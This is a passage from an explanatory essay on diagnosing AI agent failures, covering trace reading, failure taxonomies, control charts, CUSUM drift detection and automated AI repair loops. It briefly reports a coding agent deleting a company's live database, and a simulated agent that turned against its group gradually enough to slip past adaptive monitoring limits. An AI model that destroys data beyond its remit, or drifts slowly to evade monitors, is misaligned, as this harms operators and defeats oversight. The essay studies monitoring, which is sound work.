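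Dekker goes further and calls the supposed link between fewer errors and more safety a "folk model" without evidence. That is too sweeping for software. Companies that fixed the most frequent bugs in Microsoft's error reports saw crashes fall sharply. But Microsoft was counting crashes, which were the harm it wanted to prevent. Dekker's criticism applies better to an operator who counts malformed tool calls, because agents often recover from them. A new release could make fewer malformed calls and still issue more duplicate refunds.

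A label can rename a failure without explaining it, which is the most important objection for a registry. Dekker's examples include "complacency", "non-compliance" and "loss of situation awareness", which are all judgments of people for missing something that looks important in hindsight. One researcher listed "flawed decision making" among the causes of error, although a flawed decision is itself an error.

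Dekker uses the crash of ValuJet Flight 592 to show what a label like "non-compliance" can hide. Oxygen generators caught fire in the cargo hold, and the crash killed 110 people. Mechanics at a maintenance contractor had not fitted the generators with the safety caps that their instructions required, so the label is accurate. But the instructions also required the mechanics, many of them Spanish speakers, to distinguish "expired" generators from "expended" ones in English. There were no caps in Miami to fit, and prosecuting or retraining the mechanics would not have supplied them.

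Labels for agent failures can be just as uninformative. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined failures in WebShop, a simulated online shop for testing agents. Experts had listed ten failure types, including "inefficient_plan". That label covered agents that kept switching between turning pages and restarting the search without using what they had seen, but also other inefficiencies that need different remedies.

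The experts drew up this list after reading about 500 traces, so reading first does not prevent the problem if no categories can be added later. They also wrote a free-text reason for each failure, which let Lu and colleagues test a new set of categories against the same failures. Supporters of registries can fairly reply to Dekker that later readers can correct a bad label if the record includes a written account and a link to the trace. His objection applies mainly to operators who look only at the totals for each class.

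### Single causes and Hopkins's reply

Dekker also rejects the search for a single cause. He argues that causes spread out "like cracks in a window", and that the investigator decides where to stop following them. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who designed a classification scheme that Dekker attacks, agree that accidents have several causes. Unlike Dekker, they think sorting those causes helps people understand them.

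Dekker would rather study the mechanisms by which failures develop. In 1994, an airliner approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, flew into a violent change of wind. The warning signs were too ambiguous to justify breaking off the approach, and the wind changed too fast for the crew to respond once they were in it. The same mechanism could cause an accident in quite different weather. Grouping accidents by mechanism is still classification, and it is close to how a good registry defines its failure classes.

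Andrew Hopkins of the Australian National University defends the search for causes in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), a reply to a later book by Dekker that criticises the psychologist James Reason. In Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, an accident happens when several layers of protection fail together, like slices of cheese whose holes line up. Hopkins wrote the essay for a volume in Reason's honour, so it is openly partisan, but its main argument does not depend on admiring Reason.

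A cause can be necessary for an accident without being sufficient. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is sufficient to bring down the last. The failure of one layer of protection is usually not sufficient for an accident, but it is necessary if the accident would not have happened without it. Every accident has endless necessary causes, such as the injured worker coming to work that day, so investigators look for the ones somebody can control. They do not have to predict the next accident or show that they have found the only cause of the last one.

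In the double refund, the harness's short wait, the agent's unchecked retry and the payment tool's defect were all causes of this kind. The shop can still choose to repair the tool because this would prevent the most future failures. Calling the tool's defect the "root cause" misleads staff only if they take it to mean that the harness and the agent need no attention.

Hopkins and Dekker also disagree about hindsight. Dekker warns that people who know the outcome build a neat story in which those involved look careless. Hopkins accepts this danger when investigators assign blame, but considers hindsight an advantage when they want to prevent a repeat, because they can see what those involved could not. Operators of agents mostly want prevention, but a step that looks like an obvious mistake in a failed run may also occur in hundreds of successful ones. They should compare failed and successful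 runs before treating that step as the cause.

None of this justifies labels that merely rename a failure. Hopkins and Dekker agree that investigators should look behind a human error for its causes, such as a badly lit dial, and Hopkins praises Reason's model for requiring this.

### Open and axial coding

The recommended method for reading traces comes from grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967. Researchers using it develop categories from their material instead of starting with a theory. They begin with open coding, writing short descriptions of what they see without choosing from a fixed list. In axial coding, they then look for connections between these descriptions and group them into broader categories.

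In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar adapt this for developers of AI products. Someone who knows the users well collects about 100 varied traces and personally reads at least 30. For each failed run, the reader notes the first thing that went wrong, because an early error often causes the later ones. The notes should include problems that are not the model's fault, such as a shipping message without a tracking link. The reader leaves causes until later, because Husain and Shankar have found that people then write better notes and get through more traces.

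The reader then groups similar notes, names the groups and counts the failures in each. Langfuse's *Error analysis*, a guide from a company that sells software for recording traces, advises splitting any group that mixes two root causes. It also recommends labeling every trace in the sample once the categories are final. Otherwise the counts could miss failures in traces the reader saw before a category existed.

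The shop's notes might look like this (all invented):

| First thing that went wrong | Group |
|---|---|
| Payment timed out; agent paid again without checking | Repeats an action after a timeout |
| Order for a replacement kettle timed out; agent ordered a second one | Repeats an action after a timeout |
| Customer wrote "bought three weeks ago"; agent worked out the wrong date and refused the refund | Miscalculates dates |
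| Agent asked for a receipt that the customer had already attached | Overlooks attachments |
| Agent promised a confirmation email, which the shop does not send | Promises a service that does not exist |

If the shop had started with the categories "refund errors" and "delivery errors", the first two notes would have gone into different categories. The name of the group they now share describes only what the agent did, so an engineer still has to examine the tools to find out whether both accept repeated requests as new ones.

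*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* describes a case at Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry. The founder's team built a simple page that showed each conversation beside a space for notes. After reading dozens of conversations, they found that the assistant failed 66% of the time when users gave dates such as "two weeks from now". They sorted these failures into types and wrote tests for them.

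Husain and Shankar advise against writing detailed grading criteria before reading, because people checking a list can overlook problems that are not on it. They also keep AI suggestions out of the first 30 traces, since early guesses can bias the reader. An AI agent can then search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. This advice comes from experience, and they describe their guide as "sharp opinions" that hold in most cases. Lu and colleagues have gone further and automated the coding itself.

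### Criteria that change during grading

People often do not know what they will count as a failure until they have seen some. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's output. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners graded some outputs as good or bad, and the researchers' software selected the checks that best matched those grades.

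The practitioners' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Several people realised they needed to change earlier grades. One gave bad grades to outputs that did not seem bad, to be consistent with previous grades.

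Relaxing the proper-noun rule may have corrected a standard that was too strict, or it may have lowered the standard to what the model could do. Operators also risk lowering their standards as they read traces, because someone who sees the same small fault in 50 of them may stop thinking of it as a fault.

Participants had at most 40 minutes with the software, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria depended on the outputs people saw, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. But the study had only nine participants, working mostly on one short task with an old model, so it is weak evidence for how operators judge long agent runs.

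Later studies also found that evaluators' criteria changed, though none used agent traces. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 practitioners refined a language model's scores for material such as essays and job applications. They too discovered their criteria gradually, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people's evaluations of language-model answers drifted over several rounds and that evaluators disagreed with each other.

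*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, measured this more precisely. Two annotators labelled examples of antithesis, a rhetorical device, from research papers, without being told that 80 of the examples appeared twice. One annotator gave 61 of the 80 the same label both times, and the other did so for 67. The second annotator also labelled 5.6% of the examples from 2026 as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which was labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch.

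An operator comparing failure counts before and after a repair could mistake a jump like this for a change in the agent. The annotators saw their examples in random order, so a shift in their standards affected all groups of papers about equally. Operators can get the same protection by hiding the dates on old and new traces and grading them together in random order.

### How many traces to read

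Reading a sample of traces works well for common failures and badly for rare ones. If a class of failure occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen traces contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of runs with the failure | 30 traces | 100 traces | 300 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
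| 3% | 60% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

These are the best possible odds, because they assume that the reader recognises the failure every time. If the reader spots it only half the time, the chance of finding a 3% class in 100 traces falls from 95% to 78%. One example also does not show that a failure recurs. The chance of at least two examples in 100 traces is about 80% for a 3% class, but only 26% for a 1% class.

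Husain and Shankar advise reading traces until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the existing ones, a point known in grounded theory as saturation. The list may still be incomplete then, because a class that affects 5% of runs will be absent from 20 traces in a row 36% of the time.

Long traces make larger samples slow to read. A trace of 100,000 tokens contains roughly 75,000 words of English, which would take about five hours to read at 250 words a minute. A hundred of them would take 500 hours. Readers can skip most of the text, and many traces are much shorter, but Husain and Shankar still report that 60% to 80% of development time in their own projects went to error analysis and evaluation. They suggest reviewing at least 100 new traces every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between. At that rate, an operator with a million runs a day would review only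 a tiny fraction of them.

Choosing traces by a warning sign can help more than reading a larger random sample. In our invented example, the shop issued 12,000 refunds in a year, and three led to a double payment. A random sample of 100 traces would have about a 2.5% chance of including at least one of the three, and raising that chance to 95% would require reading about 7,600. All three occurred among the 60 runs in which the payment tool timed out, so staff could find them by reading just those 60 traces.

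Warning signs can miss failures, however, or flag runs that have none. Customers do not complain about failures they do not notice or have no reason to report, such as being paid twice. An automatic classifier mostly catches the kinds of failure it was built to detect, and an unusually slow run may have nothing wrong with it. Husain and Shankar therefore recommend including some random traces in every batch. Staff also need random traces, or a full count, to estimate how common a failure is.

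## The case for treating failures as a rate

An operator that knows how often its agent fails can consider whether the latest failure is more than chance. If 1% of runs have failed for months, today's failed run may differ from the successful ones only by chance. On this view, many repeated failures are part of the system's normal error rate. The operator should measure that rate, watch for changes in it and redesign the system if it is too high. Correcting failures one at a time doesn't help and can make things worse.

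### Common and special causes

The idea comes from manufacturing. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs distinguished two sources of variation in a process, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming called common causes and special causes. *The I′-chart*, a paper on quality control in health care, describes common-cause variation as the fluctuation inherent in a stable process. Special-cause variation is a sign that something has changed the process.

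Common causes of an agent's failures include randomness in the model's output, customers who write unclearly, and a prompt that leaves too much unspecified. A special cause might be a new model version or a payment tool that recently began timing out.

If a failure has a special cause, the operator should find out what changed. With a common cause, nothing has changed, and an operator who looks for a change will either find nothing or mistake a coincidence for the cause. The only remedy is to change the process itself. According to the University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment*, a teaching page on Deming's ideas, "Improvement of a stable process requires fundamental change in the process".

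Deming called adjusting a process in response to chance "tampering". *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* reports his estimate that 94% of problems are management's responsibility because they come from the system rather than a worker's mistake. That estimate was a judgment from experience, and nobody has a comparable figure for agents.

In one of Deming's demonstrations, workers drew beads at random from a box of white and red beads, and each red bead counted as a defect. Each time, some workers drew fewer red beads than others, but only by luck, so a manager who rewarded the best and warned the worst achieved nothing. An operator who tries ten prompts for a week each and keeps the one with the fewest failures may be making the same mistake.

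### Deming's funnel

A second demonstration shows how corrections can do harm. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to make it stop as close to a target as possible. The marble rolls a little differently each time. The best strategy is to aim the funnel at the target and leave it there, but many people move it after each drop to correct for the last miss. If the marble stops 3 cm too far left, they move the funnel 3 cm to the right.

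This doubles the variance, the average squared distance from the target. Put the target at 0. On drop *n*, let *a*ₙ be the funnel's position and *e*ₙ the random roll, which has variance σ². The marble stops at

*x*ₙ = *a*ₙ + *e*ₙ

The player then moves the funnel by the opposite of the miss:

*a*ₙ₊₁ = *a*ₙ − *x*ₙ = −*e*ₙ

The next marble therefore stops at

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ₊₁ − *e*ₙ

Each drop's miss now combines its own random roll with the correction for the previous roll. The two rolls are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ². Advantive's *Statistical Process Control 101* says that the "variation doubles", which is true of the variance. The typical miss grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

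Suppose a shop's agent decides how much to refund for damaged goods, and its decisions scatter around the right amount with a standard deviation of $10 (all figures are invented). It pays one customer $8 too much, so someone tells it to pay $8 less from now on. The next payment would, by chance, have been $5 too low without that change. It is now $13 too low, so someone tells the agent to pay $13 more. If every error is corrected this way, the standard deviation rises to about $14.

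The funnel shows only that changing a setting after each miss does harm when misses can fall on either side. It doesn't show that the shop should let a customer keep a mistaken payment, since reversing the payment doesn't change the agent. It also doesn't apply to a repair such as making the payment tool recognise repeated requests, because that repair has no opposite error to cause. Tampering is most likely in prompts, where a line added to make an agent more cautious after one bad refund may well cause it to refuse a good one.

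### A control chart for an agent

Operators need a way to tell when a count is too high to be chance. Shewhart devised the control chart for this purpose. It plots a count or measurement over time between an upper and a lower limit.

If a hypothetical agent completes 2,000 runs a day and 1% of them fail, the expected number of failures is 20 a day. If runs fail independently of each other, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 4.45. The usual limits are three standard deviations from the average, at about 7 and 33. Both 17 and 28 failures are within these limits, so a rise from 17 one day to 28 the next needs no explanation. Chance alone will produce 34 or more failures on roughly one day in 400.

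The limits depend on the number of runs. On a quiet Sunday with 500 runs, the operator should expect 5 failures, with an upper limit of about 11.7, or 2.3% of runs, compared with 1.7% on a full day. A fixed alarm at 2% would be too sensitive on Sundays and too slow during the week.

Failures are often not independent. An hour-long tool outage can make dozens of runs fail together, and the chart will then raise more alarms than the formula predicts. Many of those alarms will be correct, since an outage is a special cause.

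Hospitals provide some evidence that control charts help. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* reports that charts with limits help managers avoid overreacting to ordinary variation. It also cites a randomised trial in which using the charts was associated with fewer adverse outcomes of surgery. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with operators of AI agents.

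### Rare failures and many classes

Charts work less well for rare failures. Counts of rare events roughly follow the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) therefore sets the limits at the mean plus or minus three times the square root of the mean. For a failure class that occurs on average 0.5 times a day, the upper limit is 2.6, so three failures in a day raise an alarm. Even if the rate hasn't changed, three or more will happen by chance on 1.4% of days, or about five times a year. The lower limit is below zero, so no single day's count can show that the failure has become less common.

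Five false alarms a year may be tolerable for one class, but an operator with 50 such classes would get at least one on about half of days, if the classes are independent. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The last column below gives the average wait for an alarm after a new bug triples one class's rate from 0.5 to 1.5 failures a day.

| Alarm when a class has | False alarms for one class | Days with any false alarm among 50 classes | Average wait after the rate triples |
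|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more failures | 1.4% of days | 52% | 5 days |
| 4 or more failures | 0.18% of days | 8% | 15 days |
| 5 or more failures | 0.02% of days | 0.9% | 54 days |

The standard remedy for repeated testing, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. An operator who accepts a 1% risk each day across 50 classes can accept only a 0.02% risk for each class. That requires a threshold of five failures, and the tripled rate would go unnoticed for almost two months on average.

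Some popular alarms raise false alarms far more often than this. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on adult income data that had not drifted. The population stability index, a common measure, compares how old and new records are distributed across a set of ranges. With its usual threshold, it raised a false alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days at 200 records a day. The threshold ignores sample size, so small batches set it off by chance.

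Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms for three other detectors, but the paper's detailed tables list the same numbers of false alarms with and without the correction.

### Slow drift

An ordinary control chart tests each day's count separately, so it can miss a small but lasting rise. If the agent's failures rose from 20 to 25 a day, the count would pass the upper limit on only about 5% of days, so the operator would wait about 20 days on average for an alarm.

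A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a version for counts. The operator first chooses an acceptable daily average, μₐ, and an unacceptable one, μ_d, then calculates a reference value between them:

*k* = (μ_d − μₐ) / ln(μ_d / μₐ)

For averages of 20 and 25, *k* is 22.4, which rounds to 22. Each day the operator adds that day's failures minus 22 to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the operator resets it to zero, so a long run of good days cannot hide a later rise. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit, here 20. In this invented example, the true average rises on day 5.

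| Day | Failures | Failures minus 22 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 26 | +4 | 4 |
| 6 | 24 | +2 | 6 |
| 7 | 28 | +6 | 12 |
| 8 | 22 | 0 | 12 |
| 9 | 27 | +5 | 17 |
| 10 | 26 | +4 | 21 (alarm) |

No single day came near 33. With these settings, the chart would take about a week on average to detect a rise to 25, and would raise a false alarm roughly once a year, about as often as the ordinary chart. CUSUM charts are slightly slower than Shewhart's chart to detect large jumps. According to the textbook, when measurements follow a bell curve, a CUSUM chart takes an average of 2.6 observations to detect a jump of three standard deviations, and Shewhart's takes 2.0. Many factories therefore use both.

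Setting the limit still means trading false alarms against late detection. *KAISEN* (2026) tested three CUSUM limits on models that predict patients' medical risks, and no limit detected the drift in all 48 runs. The strictest limit produced no false alarms in one group of patients, but the paper warns against choosing it for that reason, because its alarm comes late and a failing model would keep scoring patients until then.

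Both kinds of chart need a stable period to compare against, and agents may not have one. A common recommendation in manufacturing is to collect 25 samples first. If an operator took one sample a day, the coding-agent harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied would have gone through 5 to 64 releases in that time.

Some systems are already getting worse when monitoring begins. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the decline in long conversations began with the first turn, which left no healthy period to use as a baseline. The researchers then removed this background decline and introduced drift on a schedule, but a CUSUM chart still detected the drift in only 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with another. This was partly because the chart's warm-up prevented it from raising an alarm until turn 40, and the first change came at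 turn 34.

Updating the baseline continuously creates a different weakness, because the baseline can adapt to a fault that develops slowly. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a group of agents that learned from each other while the correct answers to some questions changed. Fixed control limits soon flagged this ordinary learning as a fault. Limits based on the latest 200 steps avoided that, and they caught an agent that turned against the group within 10 steps. When the agent turned gradually over 800 steps, the limits moved with it and mostly missed the attack.

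### Monitoring an agent with known defects

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested statistical monitoring on an agent they knew to be faulty. The agent audited fictional manufacturing companies, looking for problems such as bills missing from the accounts. Each company had ten documents, including invoices, bank statements and shipping records. For 100 companies, the agent processed one clean set of documents and one with a planted error, such as a wrong total or a date out of order. For another 20, it processed only a clean set, bringing the total to 220 runs.

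The agent read every document as if it were an invoice, and the step that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. The agent found none of the planted errors. The researchers wanted to know whether monitoring the records of its work would reveal more than its own conclusions.

They used three kinds of check. Within-run checks applied a rule to each document or flagged documents that differed from the others in the same run, usually by more than two standard deviations. Cross-run checks compared a run with the average of all the other runs, because including an extreme run in the average would make it look more normal. A structural check tested whether the agent had processed every document it was supposed to.

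Small groups are a problem for within-run comparisons. In a group of ten values, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the average. One check had a threshold of three standard deviations, so it could not flag anything in a run of ten documents, and it recorded no findings.

The checks produced 10,453 findings. A single within-run rule accounted for 10,057, about 46 per run with little variation, because the agent kept misreading other documents as invoices. Boston and colleagues attribute 97 findings to cross-run checks, which fired in 41% of runs, and conclude that the scope of a check determines the type of failure it finds. But 74 of the 97 came from a check that they list as within-run, which weakens this conclusion.

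The structural check fired once in every run because the simulator had counted hidden files created by macOS and expected 20 documents instead of 10. The paper explains this in a footnote, but presents the result as the discovery of a gap in the system. The monitoring system sent people 243 findings to investigate, and 220 were this false alarm. The other 23 came from comparisons between runs, and the paper does not report how many of those were useful.

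The amount of variation looked the same in runs with planted errors and in clean runs, although Boston and colleagues had expected it to differ. The agent misread documents in the same way whether or not they contained an error, which hid any other differences. The study covers one early system with two defects, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere, but it does show that an extremely steady rate of findings can come from a single bug.

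### How random are a model's failures?

If an agent's failures are a background rate, they should be scattered roughly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) provides data on this for language models without tools. Its test has 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in all, that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, which let the researchers estimate how often a model would be right once and how often it would be right every time.

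| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 tries across a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers in a group had to be right. Small error rates add up when every attempt has to succeed, and an agent that takes dozens of steps has the same problem unless it can recover from its errors.

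Even so, if the five models' errors were spread evenly and independently, they would get all 16 answers right only about 60% of the time, not 85.8%. The errors were instead concentrated on particular questions. Averaged across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

How much retrying helps depends on the model. It helps Flash-Lite a great deal but GPT-6.2 Astra hardly at all, because Astra usually fails the same questions each time. Different models also often fail on the same wording. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few failures.

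Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already caused at least one model to fail, so their error rates don't represent everyday use, and agents with tools may behave differently. But the results suggest that it would be a mistake to treat failures as purely random, especially with the strongest models.

### When a stable rate hides a bug

The main objection to the rate view is that a stable rate can include a bug that someone could fix. Suppose that 8 of the invented agent's 20 daily failures occur because a tool cannot read scanned receipts, and the other 12 have unrelated causes. The bug has been there since the first day, so the total stays within the chart's limits and never triggers an alarm. An operator who took "in control" to mean "nothing to fix" would accept those 8 failures indefinitely. Boston and colleagues' agent is a real example, since a chart of its 46 findings per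 run would have looked normal.

Deming would answer that a common cause is still a cause. A stable process can consistently produce bad results, and then the system needs to change. Repairing the receipt tool or giving every payment an idempotence key changes the system, while retyping unreadable receipts by hand only corrects individual cases.

This brings the rate view close to the case for fixing whole classes of failure, but the operator still has to find the right change. The operator can't tell from the daily total that receipts are involved, but can find out by splitting it by condition, much as Microsoft's comparison of crashing computers pointed to a device driver. If 100 of the 2,000 daily runs involve a scanned receipt, 8% of those runs fail, compared with 0.6% of the others. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, although distinguishing a bug from a base rate takes more than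 one comparison.

The chart is more useful after the repair, when failures should fall to about 12 a day. That average is still inside the old limits, and the daily count would fall below the lower limit on only about 5% of days. A CUSUM chart set up to detect decreases would confirm the improvement in four or five days on average.

Rates are a poor guide to failures so serious that even one repeat is unacceptable. A coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database once, and no operator would wait for enough deletions to estimate a rate.

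## The case for letting AI systems diagnose and repair

Someone who reads 100 traces every few weeks sees almost none of what a busy agent does, whereas a language model can read every trace. Some developers therefore want AI systems to look for patterns across hundreds or thousands of runs, find the error behind each failure, and change the prompt or harness to remove it. People would review the findings and proposed repairs instead of the traces.

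Letting AI systems diagnose and repair errors only works if their diagnoses are right. A system that misjudges a cause can put a wrong repair into every later run before anyone has looked at a trace.

### How the Insights Generator works

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI that analyses hundreds of traces together. A developer asks a question, such as why an agent keeps failing at spreadsheet tasks, and the system produces a report that answers it.

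An agent called the Orchestrator runs the analysis. It first sends out agents called Scouts, which each read a small sample of traces and propose hypotheses about what goes wrong. The Scouts aim to produce many different hypotheses and don't test them. The Orchestrator then picks the most promising ones and gives each to another agent, called an Investigator.

The Investigator tests its hypothesis against every trace. To test whether the agent writes formulas as plain text, for example, it can have a smaller model check each trace. The Investigator stores the answers as a new column in a table and compares failed runs with successful ones. It then labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The Orchestrator can send out more Scouts and Investigators before it writes the report. The report includes only confirmed findings, each with its measured prevalence, the traces that show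 it and a suggested fix.

One finding concerned an agent taking Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions. In 94 of the 112 runs (84%) where the agent used Python and got the answer wrong, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. The agent cross-checked its work in 19 runs and never caught this mistake. An engineer might conclude that the agent should question its approach instead of repeating the calculation. But the 84% figure partly restates the failure, because a wrong model is one of the few explanations left when the code runs and the answer is still wrong.

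Reviewers also need to open the traces that a report cites. All 951 traces cited in the spreadsheet and exam reports existed, but only 62% of the quotations in the spreadsheet reports and 41% in the exam reports matched the trace word for word. The others may be fair paraphrases, but Manglik and colleagues could not confirm this.

The rule about confirmed findings also depends on the budget. When the researchers capped the analysis of long traces at $10 or $25 a round, the money ran out before any Investigator started, so those reports contained hypotheses that had not been tested on the full set of traces.

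### Trials with engineers

Manglik and colleagues tested whether the reports help people repair an agent. Twelve professional software engineers who build agents each had 90 minutes to improve one that edits spreadsheets. Six, chosen at random, worked from an Insights Generator report, and the other six from a report by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had used sub-agents to analyse the same traces. The engineers did not know which system had written their report. The researchers then ran each modified agent three times on 100 new tasks.

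They repeated the experiment with a harder set of office tasks, which require long work with documents and about 13 times as many tool calls. This time each group had eight engineers, with two hours each, and the test had 144 tasks.

| Agent | Spreadsheet tasks solved | Office tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 27.0% | 19.4% |
| Modified with Claude Code's report | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| Modified with the Insights Generator's report | 57.4% | 20.5% |

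On the spreadsheet tasks, the gap between the two groups was 14 percentage points (*p* = 0.016), with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 24.8. On the office tasks, the gap was two points and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.053). The Insights Generator's gain over the unmodified agent was about one point, or one and a half tasks.

The 30-point gain on spreadsheets probably overstates what the report contributed. No engineers worked without a report, so nobody knows how much they would have improved the agent on their own. The starting score is also uncertain. The engineers' instructions listed the unmodified agent's score as 44%, and it scored 41% to 44% in automated experiments on the same benchmark. The paper names GPT-5.2 as the agent's model in one place and Claude Opus 4.6 in another, which might explain the difference. If 44% is the right baseline, the agent gained nothing with Claude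 Code's report and 13 points with the Insights Generator's.

The gap between the groups does not depend on the baseline. But everyone in a group received the same report, so the trial compared just one report from each system. Another pair might have given a different result.

In a separate study, twelve experts rated every finding in one report from each system for correctness, depth, evidence and usefulness. The average ratings were almost the same, 4.25 out of 5 for the Insights Generator and 4.22 for Claude Code. But the experts hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.10. This is a problem for a method that relies on people to review what AI systems find. The experts spent only five to ten minutes on each finding, so a longer review might produce more agreement.

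AI judges are not an obvious substitute. Manglik and colleagues had a model check findings against the traces they cited, then removed those it flagged as unsupported. Two AI judges compared the reports with and without this filtering and preferred the unfiltered report in 13 of 16 comparisons, apparently because it contained more findings.

### An automatic repair loop

The researchers also replaced the engineers with a coding agent. In each round, the agent under repair attempts a set of training tasks, the Insights Generator analyses the new traces, and the coding agent edits the prompt and harness. The edited agent then attempts separate validation tasks. The loop stops after two rounds without an improvement of at least one percentage point, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. An operator would keep the version that did best on the validation tasks, and a final set of test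 tasks measures how well it performs.

| What the coding agent received | Spreadsheets, first trial | Spreadsheets, second trial | Office tasks, version chosen by validation | Office tasks, best version in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator report | 80% | 88% | 28 of 144 | 42 of 144 |
| Claude Code report | 76% | 82% | 23 | 32 |
| Traces without a report | not tested | 83% | 39 | 39 |
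| Neither traces nor a report | 80% | 76% | 35 | 35 |

The unmodified agent solved 41% to 44% of the spreadsheet tasks and an average of 30.8 office tasks. Most of the improvement on spreadsheets required no diagnosis. In the first trial, a coding agent that saw only the source code raised the score to 80%, as did one with an Insights Generator report. In the second trial, the agent with the report scored about five points higher than the one with the raw traces.

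Manglik and colleagues emphasise that the best version solved 42 of the office tasks. They call this an upper bound, because an operator would not have known which version to choose. The version that did best on validation solved 28, slightly fewer than the unmodified agent, while a coding agent with only the traces solved 39. Each office result comes from a single trial, so differences of a few tasks mean little.

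The loop found real bugs, some of them in the harness. According to the first spreadsheet report, 84% of failures in that round came from the agent writing formulas into cells as plain text. By the third round, the report had identified a fault in the harness, which tried to run ordinary English text as Python if the model's answer contained no code block. The fifth report found that the agent was using a feature that the installed version of a spreadsheet library no longer had.

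A coding agent can also make things worse if it doesn't see what its last change did. In the first trial, the coding agent without traces or a report added a line to the prompt telling the spreadsheet agent to write its best estimate instead of leaving a cell empty. Some cells were supposed to be empty, and the score fell from 80% to 58%. Filling those cells caused 12 of the 13 failures on tasks the spreadsheet agent had previously solved, and the next round did not repair the damage.

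The loop that used Insights Generator reports recovered from a similar mistake on the office tasks. The coding agent had added a planning step, and the office agent then handed in plans instead of answers. The next report identified the problem, and the coding agent removed the step.

Keeping old versions may also help. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that changes both the harness and the model. The loop stores every version it has tried, including unsuccessful ones, and can start the next change from any of them. A new version replaces the current one only if it scores better on validation tasks by a set margin. When the researchers restricted the loop to the latest version, its accuracy fell in the fourth round, and it finished below the full loop and two other variants. The full loop's accuracy also fell in that round,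 but it recovered by combining stored model weights with newer harnesses.

### What it costs to read every trace

A spreadsheet report cost about $17 for 250 traces, or 7 cents per trace. For the longer office traces, an uncapped analysis cost about $174 a round for 236 traces, or 74 cents each. If costs grew in proportion, an operator with 2,000 runs a day would pay between $136 and about $1,470 a day to analyse them all, which is still far cheaper than paying people to read them.

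Switching to GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheaper open-weight model, cut the cost of an office report from $174 to $19, and the version chosen by validation solved the same 28 tasks. But when Manglik and colleagues capped spending on the analysis at $10, $25 or $50 a round, none of the systems they tested clearly improved on the unmodified agent.

An operator could also save money by analysing all failed runs and only a sample of successful ones for comparison.

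### Finding the first wrong step

Comparing many runs doesn't help with a serious failure that has happened only once. The operator has to find where the failed run went wrong, a task known as failure attribution.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that had to count the films shared by two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth on one of them. This error led the system to answer five instead of six at step 19.

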